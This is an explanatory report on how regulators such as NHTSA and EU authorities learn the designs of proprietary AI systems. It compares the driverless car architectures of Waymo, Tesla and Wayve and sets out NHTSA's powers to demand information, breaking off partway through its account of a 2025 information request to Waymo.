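# How regulators obtain accurate technical knowledge of proprietary AI system designs

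## What does a regulator need to know about an AI system's design, and why does it not know it already?

A regulator is a public body that makes or enforces rules for an industry, and it can do this well only if it has a fair idea of what the industry makes. Getting that knowledge is hard with artificial intelligence (AI) because the officials who judge whether a system is safe enough, and the academics and consultants who advise them, usually start out knowing much less about it than the company that built it. The company knows the system's parts, the data that went into it and what went wrong during development.

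Driverless cars show the problem. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task under stated conditions, without a human driver. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal agency that writes vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls. NHTSA wrote in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), a proposal for a voluntary oversight scheme, that the public had little information even on basic facts, such as how many driverless vehicles were on the road and where. It added that the available information was "often filtered through the companies" promoting the technology.

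General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots and agents, raise the same difficulty in a newer field of law.

### Five kinds of design knowledge

"Design" covers more here than a blueprint would. A regulator may need to know:

- The architecture, meaning the parts that make up the system and how information passes between them. In a car, one piece of software may find the pedestrians while another picks the path, or a single network may do both.
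- The training data and method. Much of what a modern AI system does comes from training, in which a program adjusts the numbers inside a network until its outputs fit a large body of examples or score well against some measure. It matters which examples the developer chose, and what the measure rewarded.
- The exact version in use. The same car may run different software in March and in April, and an investigator needs the software that was running at the time of the crash.
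- The systems and people outside the product that help run it. A driverless car may depend on maps, on servers and on remote assistance, which is staff outside the vehicle who advise the car when it asks for help. A chatbot may depend on separate filters that screen what goes in and out.
- How the whole thing behaves, as far as tests, failure records and known limits can tell.

Lawmakers have drawn up a similar list. *Annex IV* of the European Union's AI Act lists the technical documentation companies must prepare for "high-risk" systems. It covers how software components "build on or feed into each other", where the training data came from, how the company selected and labelled them, and how the current version relates to earlier ones. It also covers outside hardware and software, human oversight, and test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. Beyond describing the finished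 product, companies must record the rationale and assumptions behind their key design choices. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amendment of July 2026 moved the start for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

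A safety regulator can't always learn why a system failed by watching what it does. Suppose a driverless van rolls through roadworks at dusk, past a worker holding up a stop sign. The video shows what the van did, but not what caused it. The camera software may have missed the sign, or it may have found the sign and the planning software gave more weight to the green light behind it. The van may also have sent a query to a remote adviser, who looked at a poor picture and told it to carry on.

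Two weeks later the company sends out an update, and the van now stops at that spot twenty times out of twenty. The van could pass this test whether or not the underlying problem is fixed. If the engineers retrained the camera software on many pictures of hand-held signs in bad light, the fix will probably carry over to other roadworks. If they added a note to the map for that one street, it will not. If the adviser was the cause, neither change will fix the problem.

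*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines disputes over access to automated systems, including FST, a program that weighed DNA evidence in criminal cases. An audit of FST's source code found a decision to leave out genetic locations that carried little information. This omission could make guilt look more likely than it was, and nobody could have found it in the description of the method. The auditors had the code only because a court in an earlier case had ordered its release. Cen and colleagues conclude that many different programs can fit the same description of a method, and the harm may lie in a threshold or data-processing step that distinguishes one of them from the rest.

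A regulator does not need all five kinds of knowledge before it acts. A bad enough crash record can justify taking cars off the road whatever the cause. Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often substitute for another. For example, good documentation and enough computing power to run systematic tests may partly make up for not seeing a model's insides.

Nobody knows some of what a regulator would like to know, so a company that hands over everything it has may also be unable to say why its van failed to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, found that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output in models with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. US enforcement agencies similarly said in a joint statement that the workings of automated systems may be unclear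 to "even the developer of the tool". The statement is quoted in *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information policy agency.

### Why the company knows more

Economists use the term "information asymmetry" when one side has relevant facts that the other lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers of general-purpose models know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how the models performed on internal tests, but do not disclose much of this information.

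Trade secrecy is the obvious reason. A design that cost a great deal to develop loses value if competitors can read it, and publishing details can also help attackers. Authors who sued Meta over the training of its language models came up against its statement that it withheld the mix of data behind Llama 2 "for competitive reasons". Secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on copyrighted work without a licence, and an outsider cannot easily tell a good reason from a bad one. Courts have mostly sided with secrecy, at least where the party seeking disclosure is weak. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which a party contested access to the source code of TrueAllele, another DNA program, and the court declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

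A regulator is in a stronger position than a criminal defendant, though, so secrecy alone does not explain its ignorance. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that drug companies have to let inspectors into their factories, tax authorities can demand financial records and antitrust officials can subpoena commercial details. In those fields, governments first decided what firms had to do, then gained a right to the relevant information. The paper argues that governments had not decided whether and how to regulate AI, so they had no settled view of what to ask for. This argument fits general-purpose models better than cars, because carmakers' duty to sell vehicles free of safety defects long predates driving software.

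An accurate description of an AI system can also go out of date quickly. A brake design stays roughly as the factory made it, but a developer can replace driving software or a chatbot's model within weeks, while legislation typically takes years. The developer may also retire the old version before anyone examines it, leaving an investigator to study its successor.

Much of the useful knowledge was never written down. An engineer may remember why the team chose a threshold, which earlier design it dropped, and what worried people in testing, while the file records only the final number. Some facts about use also go unrecorded. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) separates "upstream" information, about how a developer built a system, from "downstream" information, about what happens when people use it. Downstream information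 is found at the organisations that deploy the system, and often nobody collects it.

For robotaxis, knowledge of the system's design and knowledge of its use are mostly held together, because the companies that build the driving systems, or their partners, also own and run the fleets. For general-purpose models, that knowledge is split. One model may support applications in medicine, finance and education, and its developer may know little about them.

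Outsiders also cannot recover the missing facts by building a copy, because developing a leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Companies also keep stronger models in-house than they sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a product on the market can be observed through user complaints, outside research and the attention of competitors. None of these signals exist for a model that only the developer's own staff use, and a regulator may not know about it at all.

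### Whether the regulator sees the design before sale

How much a vehicle regulator knows about a car when it goes on sale depends heavily on which of two legal arrangements the regulator works under.

Under European type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer can market it. EU law defines type approval as a procedure in which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant administrative and technical requirements (EUR-Lex, 2024). *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, from the European road safety organisation ETSC, contrasts this with self-certification in the United States, where the manufacturer itself declares that a vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) and can then sell it without an authority's approval. NHTSA does not issue approval stickers or certificates, but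 it has run its own tests since 1968 to check whether vehicles comply with the standards.

As of January 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards contained no performance standard specifically for automated driving systems. A manufacturer could take a car that met the existing standards, on things like windows and mirrors, add software that drives it, and put it on the road "without further action from NHTSA". The agency therefore oversaw the driving system mostly after the cars were operating, through its power to enforce recalls of vehicles with dangerous defects.

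The main exception is a vehicle that departs from the standards, such as one built without mirrors because it will have no human driver. Its maker may need an exemption, and the application gives the agency information about the vehicle in advance. A 2025 NHTSA proposal, since withdrawn, would have gone further. Companies that volunteered would have submitted information up front on the design and capabilities of their systems, along with an independent assessment of the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

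Type approval lets an authority examine a design before sale, but this is useful only if the authority has something to check the design against and does the checking itself. A United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving only in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In aviation, the manufacturer of the Boeing 737 MAX had won wide freedom to certify its own work, and Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, counts the 737 MAX disasters among the results of that arrangement. Approval before sale also doesn't cover later changes to the software unless the company has to return to the authority when it changes the design.

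### Three routes to knowledge

Under any legal arrangement, a regulator can learn about an AI system's design by being told about it, by examining it directly, or by employing people who already know it.

Regulators get most of their information from companies, through published safety reports, answers to formal questions and compulsory notices. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021, for instance, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving, and by January 2025 the agency had received hundreds of reports about driverless operations. This route requires few resources, and it is the only one of the three routes that can produce an official explanation of a design choice from the company that made it. But the company chooses the wording. Von Knebel uses the term "information capture" for cases where firms overwhelm a regulator with complex material, or share only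 selected evidence, and the regulator has no means of checking. Public bodies that buy AI face a similar problem. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) describes them as making concrete decisions while relying largely on what vendors provide. Peer review does not guarantee an independent check either. In one New Jersey case about TrueAllele, the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies before the court.

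A regulator can look for itself by inspecting code, records and premises, or by running tests. It then doesn't have to rely on the company's wording, but it usually still needs the company's cooperation. Testing also has the weakness shown in the van example. NHTSA conceded in 2025 that no available test method could conclusively determine whether an automated driving system was safe.

People who have built such systems know things that the documents leave out. A regulator can hire them, or borrow them through a secondment, a temporary posting from a company or university. But according to Von Knebel, almost all of the relevant expertise is inside the regulated companies, which pay more than governments do. A recruit's knowledge also starts to go out of date once they leave the company.

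All three routes depend on both the legal authority to obtain information and the capacity to understand it. NTIA quotes a list by Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution of what many agencies lack, which includes the authority to subpoena code, models and documentation and, as a separate item, the technical ability to audit the systems.

Article 8 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), in the version that applies in Britain, lets the authority that checks vehicles on the market demand documentation "including access to software and algorithms". This power does not guarantee that the authority has staff who can understand the algorithms. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a regulator can order a company to be transparent and still be unable to judge whether it has been.

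Outsiders who get access to training data can still have a lot of work to do, as The New York Times found when it sued OpenAI over the use of its articles. OpenAI gave the newspaper's side two virtual machines for searching the training data. After the searchers had spent more than 150 hours on the work, the programs and results on one machine disappeared, and each side blamed the other. The newspaper then argued that OpenAI was in the best position to find the articles.

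A regulator with technical capacity also needs the legal authority to demand information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a circular problem in some AI laws: a regulator may demand information only from companies the law covers, but whether a company is covered depends on facts the regulator cannot yet demand, such as how much computation went into a model.

Outside advisers have the least authority. A professor or think-tank researcher may understand driving software better than the officials do, but unless they used to work at a company or it has let them in under a confidentiality agreement, they mostly depend on its papers, patents, blog posts, safety reports and conference talks. Companies publish when it suits them and rarely mark old papers as superseded. An adviser who learned the field from such papers can therefore give a careful, well-sourced account of a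 design that the company has since replaced, as has happened with the architecture of driverless cars.

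## How do driverless cars work now, and how does that differ from the picture regulators and advisers have used?

In December 2020 NHTSA asked the public how it should judge the safety of an automated driving system. Nobody could yet buy a vehicle with such a system in the United States, and most companies testing one still kept a safety driver on board. The request was an "advance notice of proposed rulemaking", the stage at which an agency floats ideas before it drafts a rule. In it, NHTSA (2020) proposed to concentrate on four functions:

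- Sensing is how the system receives information about its surroundings through its sensors.
- Perception is how it detects and categorises other road users, signs and signals, and conditions such as rain or roadworks.
- Planning is how it analyses the situation, works out a route and decides how to respond to what it has detected.
- Control is how it carries out the plan through the rest of the vehicle, for example by steering and braking.

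NHTSA thought it might be too early for binding standards on driving software, because a premature standard could measure the wrong thing and give "an unreliable sense of security". It still expected to set them eventually, and suggested that elements of the four functions could become new federal standards. It asked which aspects of each function manufacturers should have to certify.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates crashes and makes recommendations, replied two months later. It accepted that the four functions were necessary but wrote that they were "not sufficient to ensure ADS safety" (NTSB, 2021). Safety also depended on the vehicle's other capabilities and on how the system interacted with people inside and outside the vehicle. The board had investigated two crashes involving problems that good scores on all four functions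 would not have exposed. In Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian after Uber had switched off the car's built-in collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. In Las Vegas, a shuttle company had told NHTSA that a trained attendant would always be in a position to take over, but when the shuttle crashed, the attendant couldn't easily reach the controls.

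The four functions are jobs that any driving system has to do, in 2026 as in 2020. Neither agency claimed that driving software came in four pieces, but it was easy to read the list of functions as a list of parts because much of the industry once built its software that way. Alex Kendall co-founded the London company Wayve in 2017. In a November 2025 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he recalled that the standard approach in 2017 split driving into perception, planning, mapping and control, and that engineers built most of it by hand.

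This matters for testing because NHTSA wanted measures that would show systems performing the four functions "with a high level of proficiency". To score perception separately, a tester needs an output from it, such as a list of detected objects to compare with what was actually in the street. Older designs produced such a list, but in newer ones it may be only part of what the perception software passes on.

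### Inside a Waymo car

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, described its current system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* in December 2025. The system is built around a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to several tasks. In one of Waymo's examples, a vehicle is on fire in the road ahead, but the lane beside it is clear.

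A network that Waymo calls the sensor fusion encoder combines data over time from the cameras, the radar and the lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off things. It produces two kinds of output. One is a description that a person could read, with labelled objects, such as a stationary vehicle and its distance in metres. The other is a set of embeddings, rows of numbers whose meaning the network developed on its own during training. The encoder is the fast part of the system. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said that "milliseconds really matter" when, for example, an object appears from behind a parked car.

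He was speaking to the journalist Timothy Lee, whose Understanding AI article *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains what the embeddings are for. In early systems, a programmer decided what to record about each object. For a vehicle, the record might include its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on, and the planning software received no other information about it. With a learned format, the numbers for a pedestrian might also capture the position of the head and arms, if keeping that information led to better driving in training. Lee suspects that Waymo uses a technique like the one in MoST, a research paper it published in 2024, but the company gave him few details.

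A vision-language model (VLM), a network that handles both images and text, runs alongside the encoder. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and then tuned it on driving data. Even if the encoder correctly detects that the lane next to the burning vehicle is free, the VLM can identify the fire as a reason to turn round or take another street.

Both networks feed a third, the world decoder. It predicts what other road users will do, produces detailed maps and generates possible trajectories (paths with timing) for the car. It also produces signals that help check those trajectories.

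As the final step, a separate validation layer on board the car verifies each trajectory the main model generates. Waymo later described this layer as AI-based too in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), and said that it tests plans against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". This resembles the NTSB's 2021 suggestion that collision avoidance technology could serve as a redundant system when the driving software fails to react.

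Waymo first trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in the car in real time. It then uses distillation to train smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do, and the students run on the vehicle. Waymo makes two other teacher-student pairs from the same foundation model. One is a simulator that generates practice traffic, and the other is a "critic" that flags poor behaviour in driving logs. Flagged events become training material for the next version of the driver, which Waymo tests in simulation before release.

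A regulator who asks Waymo for "the model" would therefore have to specify which one. Waymo says the onboard system mirrors the structure of the large one, but a student model can behave differently from its teacher in unusual cases, which are the ones an investigator cares about. The simulator and the critic also matter, though neither is in the car, because a fault in the driving model could go uncorrected if the critic fails to detect it.

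The system still performs all four of NHTSA's functions, but they are no longer cleanly separated. Perception is spread over two networks, and the VLM does something close to planning when it signals that the car should avoid a clear lane. The decoder forecasts other people's movements, draws maps and plans the car's path together. If the car had driven past the burning vehicle, it would be hard to say whether perception or planning was at fault.

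### What "end-to-end" means

Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI, pointed out that "end-to-end" describes how a driving system is trained, not how many parts its network has. A system can therefore be both "modular" and "end-to-end", although people in the industry often treat the two as mutually exclusive.

When engineers train a perception network separately, on labelled pictures, they score it on whether its labels are right. If the network correctly labels a child at the kerb "pedestrian, standing still" but the car then brakes too late, that failure does not change the network, because its label was correct.

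In end-to-end training, the whole network proposes a path, and a program compares it with what a good driver did. The program then works backwards from the error to calculate how much a slight change to each adjustable number, in every part of the network, would have increased or reduced it. Engineers call these quantities gradients. The program shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then moves on to the next example. After enough examples, the perception part has learned to pass on whatever information helps the car brake in time, even if nobody included it in the labels.

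As Anguelov put it, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." Waymo's commercial system is an example, because during training, error signals travel from the decoder back into both the encoder and the VLM.

Waymo has also built an undivided system called EMMA, a research model based on Gemini that it published in 2024. EMMA takes camera images, a routing command such as "turn left" and a description of the car's recent movement, and produces the points the car should drive through next. The researchers reported that it had poor spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power. Dolgov told Lee that a design like this makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

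Lee wrote his article to correct the belief, which he found especially common among Tesla fans, that Tesla uses modern AI while Waymo still depends on clunky handwritten rules. He concluded that this was untrue, or at least greatly exaggerated. The Japan Times had also contrasted Tesla's reliance on cameras and AI with Waymo's "rules-based AI approach" in 2025.

Reuters reported in July 2026 that Waymo uses end-to-end AI but still relies on a conventional rules-based approach as well, with written code and maps, which it considers necessary for safety (*Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, Claims Journal, 2026). This fits Lee's account if a trained network proposes how to drive and the fixed rules are mostly in the layer that checks its proposals. But Waymo calls that layer AI-based, and an outsider cannot tell from these descriptions how much of it is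 code that an inspector could read line by line.

Modules make a system easier to examine. Lee gives the example of the sensor fusion encoder. If engineers know what was in a scene, they can check whether the encoder listed it. But the decoder also receives the embeddings, which have no labels, so an inspector could confirm that the encoder had listed the worker with the stop sign and still not know whether that entry affected the car's path.

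### What Tesla and Wayve say about theirs

In an October 2025 post, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, explained the company's approach to Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that still leaves a human driver responsible in customers' cars. He described a single network that takes in camera images, sound, maps, navigation data and the car's motion, and outputs driving commands. The post appears in translation in Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025).

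He estimated that the last 30 seconds of video from seven cameras, at 36 frames a second and 5 million pixels a frame, contains about 1.5 billion patches of five by five pixels. With the other inputs, he put the total at roughly 2 billion, which the network must reduce to two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration.

Tesla used to build separate modules, which Elluswamy has said were much easier to debug. One of his reasons for giving them up was that some judgements are too hard to write down as rules. "Never enter the oncoming lane" is usually an excellent rule, but a sensible driver would break it to get round a deep puddle covering their own lane if the oncoming lane was empty for as far as the cameras reach. He also argued that there is no good place to separate perception from planning. A car should respond differently to chickens that want to cross the road and geese that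 are just standing there, but an animal's intentions are awkward to define as a field in a database.

With so many inputs, the network may learn a coincidence. Replying to Elluswamy's post, the blogger qwagrox gave the example of a network that learns to brake whenever the car in front shows its brake lights, when the real reason to stop was usually a red traffic light further on. Elluswamy called it extremely hard to learn the right causes and avoid the spurious ones. His answer was to use data from Tesla's fleet, which by his count drives the equivalent of 500 years every day.

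Although Tesla's system is described as one network, it also produces outputs that people can inspect. According to Elluswamy, it can reconstruct the scene in three dimensions in about 220 milliseconds, and version 14 of FSD was already running a small model that reasons in ordinary language. These outputs help with debugging, but an investigator would want evidence that a sentence the model produces about its driving actually caused the car to drive that way.

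Wayve licenses its software to carmakers and designs it to work with whatever sensors they choose. Kendall said in an interview that Wayve replaced the old chain of components with one end-to-end network. But he also said that it wasn't enough to add data and "hope that hallucinations go away", and that Wayve needed an architecture for which it could make a safety case. Reuters reported that the driving engine produces a "safety map" of the surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths. Lee found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram but no details of how it worked. He thought it sounded a little like Waymo's sensor fusion encoder.

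Nissan plans to put Wayve's software in a van in Japan by March 2028, but its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Kendall disputes that such networks are still uninterpretable, and says that engineers now have good tools for studying them. But he also thinks it naive to expect to trace an outcome to a single line of code. If he is right about that, there is no faulty line for a crash investigator to find in Wayve's system or in the learned parts of Waymo's.

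### The argument of August 2026

In the ten lessons it published in August 2026, Waymo argued against "pure" end-to-end systems, meaning networks that turn raw pixels directly into steering commands. It also derided the industry's early habit of using separate models for pedestrians, cars and green lights as "modular spaghetti", and said that a few large models work better. Waymo objected to using only one model because when a pure system makes a mistake, it is hard to find out why, and there is no independent check to stop the mistake from affecting how the car drives.

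Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo vice president who wrote the post, was blunter in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He said that even the best models "still hallucinate", and that a car on the road has no refresh button. Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. He extended the argument to sensors and maps, saying that software can't make up for what the sensors miss. Waymo's map acts as a kind of memory, so the onboard computer can use its processing power for whatever has changed.

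Waymo's rivals had already disagreed publicly. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, had told Reuters the month before that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee. Kendall had said in 2025 that adding hard constraints to a learned system often gets "the worst of both worlds", or just adds cost. Elluswamy said at a conference in January 2026 that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", Finviz reported. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* treated the August post as a rebuke of Tesla and included no response from Tesla.

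Waymo has more evidence for its position than Tesla. Electrek reported that Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid driverless rides a week, while Tesla had confirmed only 380,000 unsupervised miles in the first year of its robotaxi programme. Waymo's record is evidence that its combination works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the validation layer, because Waymo also differs from Tesla in its sensors, maps and years of practice. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be quicker to develop but that he "wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other".

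All of these descriptions are also sales material. Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt reward a long head start in testing and data, which Waymo has. Wayve and Tesla have the opposite incentive. Lee suspects that they play down the modules in their own systems because investors like the story of a radical break with the incumbents, and he thinks the real differences are smaller than either side wants to admit. The disagreement is still useful to regulators, because each company has a motive to point out weak spots in its rivals' designs, and regulators can begin by asking about those.

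### One adviser's account, checked by date

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who became NHTSA's senior safety adviser in 2021, has often explained driverless cars to the public. Her explanations show how hard it is for a well-qualified outsider to keep up with the technology, and how much a fair judgment of a technical claim depends on when it was made.

She made her best-known remark in 2021, before the NHTSA job. In *Self-driving cars might never be able to drive themselves*, she told the radio host Molly Wood that if a network learns to recognise stop signs from a million images and a sign "doesn't match exactly those images, then it can't recognize it". She said a strand of kudzu, a climbing vine, across the top fifth of the sign would be enough to stop the network recognising it.

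After her appointment, Tesla supporters dug up the remark. An EV Obsession article by a self-described Tesla supporter quoted a Twitter user who objected that the whole point of training a network is to recognise things that are not perfect matches. The user said that the network learns the red octagon and the white letters, and would ignore the leaves as noise.

The critics were right about the literal claim. No two camera frames are identical, so a network that needed an exact match would never recognise a stop sign. But the critics also overreached. It takes testing to find out whether a given network copes with a given vine, and the Twitter user, who scolded Cummings for not trying it on a Tesla, didn't report a test either.

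Elon Musk wrote that Cummings's record was "extremely biased against Tesla", and some of his fans sent death threats, according to Autoblog's *Elon Musk's worst nightmare* (2023). Cummings does not seem to have answered the stop sign criticism directly. She had made her argument more carefully in an academic paper published that spring, *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021). There she blamed failures on a lack of contextual reasoning, a claim that does not depend on exact matches.

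In 2023, after her time at the agency, she wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the AI in vehicles rests on "the same principles as ChatGPT" and other large language models. She explained that both use statistics to guess what comes next, such as a word or a steering input, and give heavy weight to the most recent words or actions.

This was true at a very general level. Both are neural networks that learn from examples and produce estimates, and both can fail on inputs unlike anything in their training. But it was too general to be a useful description of how cars worked in 2023, and it was partly wrong. A network that sorts images into cars, pedestrians and trees does a different job from one that continues a text, and Cummings's own article described the driving system as working from a database of labelled images. Many systems at the time passed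 the results to separate planning software, much of it written by hand. According to Lee, Tesla dropped its modular code only around that time. Cummings also described driverless cars and ordinary driver assistance in the same way, although their internal designs could differ a great deal.

One of her examples shows what the comparison with chatbots leaves out. In March 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise's explanation, as she reported it, was that a model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected lidar data that gave the correct position. This supports her broader point about bad guesses. But to understand the crash, an investigator also needs to know that the software overruled a correct, separate measurement, and nothing about how chatbots work would prompt a question about that.

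Waymo's researchers gave her comparison some support, also in 2023, when they presented MotionLM at a computer vision conference. The model forecasts how road users will move by treating small movements as words. It picks each movement based on the scene and the movements so far, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. It can do this for several road users jointly, so a forecast that one car will slow affects the forecast for another. In a 2025 talk, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, the Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke summed up the idea as "trajectories as sentences in a new language" and described the architecture as similar to that of a large language model.

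So in at least one piece of Waymo research, the comparison with next-word prediction was nearly exact, but it applied only to forecasting. MotionLM did not recognise stop signs or turn the wheel, and a conference paper does not establish what was running in the cars.

Since then the industry has moved towards Cummings's description. Waymo's cars now have a component trained with Gemini, a large language model that also handles images. Waymo's researchers have refined MotionLM by training it on preferences between its possible outputs, as is done with chatbots, but they inferred the preferences from recorded driving instead of asking people to rank the outputs. They also found that performance improves with size and data, as it does for language models. Tesla has put a small language-based reasoning model into FSD. Cummings's account of cars steering by recent habit still doesn't fit Waymo,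 where the VLM gives hints, a faster network with lidar handles the geometry, and another layer checks the result. Waymo's reason for this design is that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and weak on spatial awareness, and her warnings would have supported the same arrangement.

Cummings went back to an older picture when she spoke to the podcaster Ian Krietzberg, apparently in late 2024. She described perception, planning and actuation components, which is close to NHTSA's 2020 list, though she warned that she was "grossly oversimplifying". She also called hallucination the likely "number one showstopper" for self-driving cars and said that companies didn't want to admit it. Less than two years later, Thirumalai said that the best models hallucinate, and used this to argue for Waymo's design over its competitors'.

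Her forecasts have been less accurate than her warnings. In 2021 she told Wood that Tesla would never have a robotaxi programme, and it now has a small one. She also predicted that no company would have a viable commercial service until the industry fundamentally changed its approach. Waymo's ride numbers are evidence against that prediction, although she could fairly reply that the approach did change.

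It is hard to see how she could have known how the cars worked in 2024. Waymo published EMMA that autumn as research with known obstacles to use on the road, and did not explain what its commercial cars ran on until December 2025. An outside expert who had read all of Waymo's papers would still have had to guess which of the methods were used in its cars. Lee was still guessing about MoST even after Waymo's explanation.

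## What can NHTSA make a company reveal?

Lee had to guess about MoST because journalists can't compel a company to answer questions, but NHTSA can. Section 30166 of Title 49 of the US Code authorises the agency to conduct any investigation needed to enforce the vehicle safety law, and to demand reports. Its tools range from a routine crash form to questions that a company must answer under oath.

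### Crash reports

The Standing General Order is the mildest of these tools, and it applies even when nobody at NHTSA suspects a problem. Companies must report crashes involving automated driving or certain driver assistance systems within a set time of learning about them. Before the order, the agency heard about such crashes from the news, the police or companies that chose to report them, according to its July 2026 notice, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*.

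On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. NHTSA opened an investigation the day it got the report. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA's opening summary, already describes the SUV, the crossing guard and the other children nearby. NHTSA still had to find out how Waymo intended its cars to behave around schools at drop-off time.

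NHTSA narrowed the order with an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies no longer have to report some kinds of crash that seldom led the agency to follow up, or in which the automation probably played little part. When several companies are connected with one crash, they no longer all have to report it, and a company no longer has to file a report for a month in which it had no crashes. NHTSA says most of the crashes that were reportable before still are. The agency probably lost a little knowledge through these changes, because it could previously compare two accounts of one crash and hold a company to a written statement that it had had no crashes.

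Between June and the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance systems. By July 2026, its contacts with companies under the amended order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

But the order covers only crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), part of an investigation into odd behaviour by Waymo's cars, lists 31 incidents. Twenty came from companies' crash reports, and the other 11 came from posts on Reddit, Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, including one about a Waymo in Phoenix that kept leaving its lane while following a trailer carrying a tree.

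A car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't trigger a crash report either. News coverage prompted the school bus investigation of October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency had to estimate how many vehicles it was investigating, and put the number at 2,000. In December Waymo put it at 3,067.

### Orders to answer questions

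Once NHTSA has opened an investigation, it can send the company an information request, a letter with numbered questions and a deadline, and enforce it with daily fines. The company must hand over whatever it has by the deadline, even if NHTSA has granted it more time for the rest. If it can't answer a question, it must explain why. If it withholds a document as legally privileged, it must list the document and give the grounds.

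NHTSA's standard definition of "document" fills most of a page and includes emails, appointment books and "jottings". The agency asks for drafts of test reports as well as the final versions. The drafts may preserve some of the reasoning that a final report leaves out.

Section 30166 also allows NHTSA to issue a special order, which can require a company to answer specific questions under oath. NHTSA can also open an audit query, an investigation into whether a company is meeting its legal duties. It opened one in 2025 over Tesla's late crash reports.

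A company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must file a public recall report describing the defect, how it was discovered and how the company will fix it. This report is often the only place where outsiders can read the company's own explanation of a failure.

### The letter to Waymo

On 3 December 2025 NHTSA sent long information requests to Waymo and Tesla. The Waymo letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), concerned a car that came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. The car passed the bus's crossing arm, close to children getting off, then turned left across the front of the bus and went past the extended stop arm on the other side.

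NHTSA defined the system under investigation as the software, hardware, data and any related systems "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to its operation. The agency had already used this definition in its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024). Under this definition, Waymo cannot limit its answers to the computer in the car. The definition clearly covers maps and remote assistance, but it is less clear whether it covers the teacher model, the simulator and the critic, which Waymo uses only in development. NHTSA's separate request for every relevant simulation and evaluation may cover them.

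The first request was for a full description of Waymo's approach to stopped school buses. NHTSA wanted to know what remote assistance does in that situation, and by what criteria the software or the remote staff decide that the car may proceed. For each incident it asked for:

- the software version, precisely enough to distinguish one update from the next;
- the time at which the car asked for remote help, and video of any remote involvement;
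- a video with synchronised drawings of the path the car planned and the trajectories it predicted for other road users;
- a brief explanation of the decision-making that led to the violation.

NHTSA also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, a figure needed to turn a count of violations into a rate.

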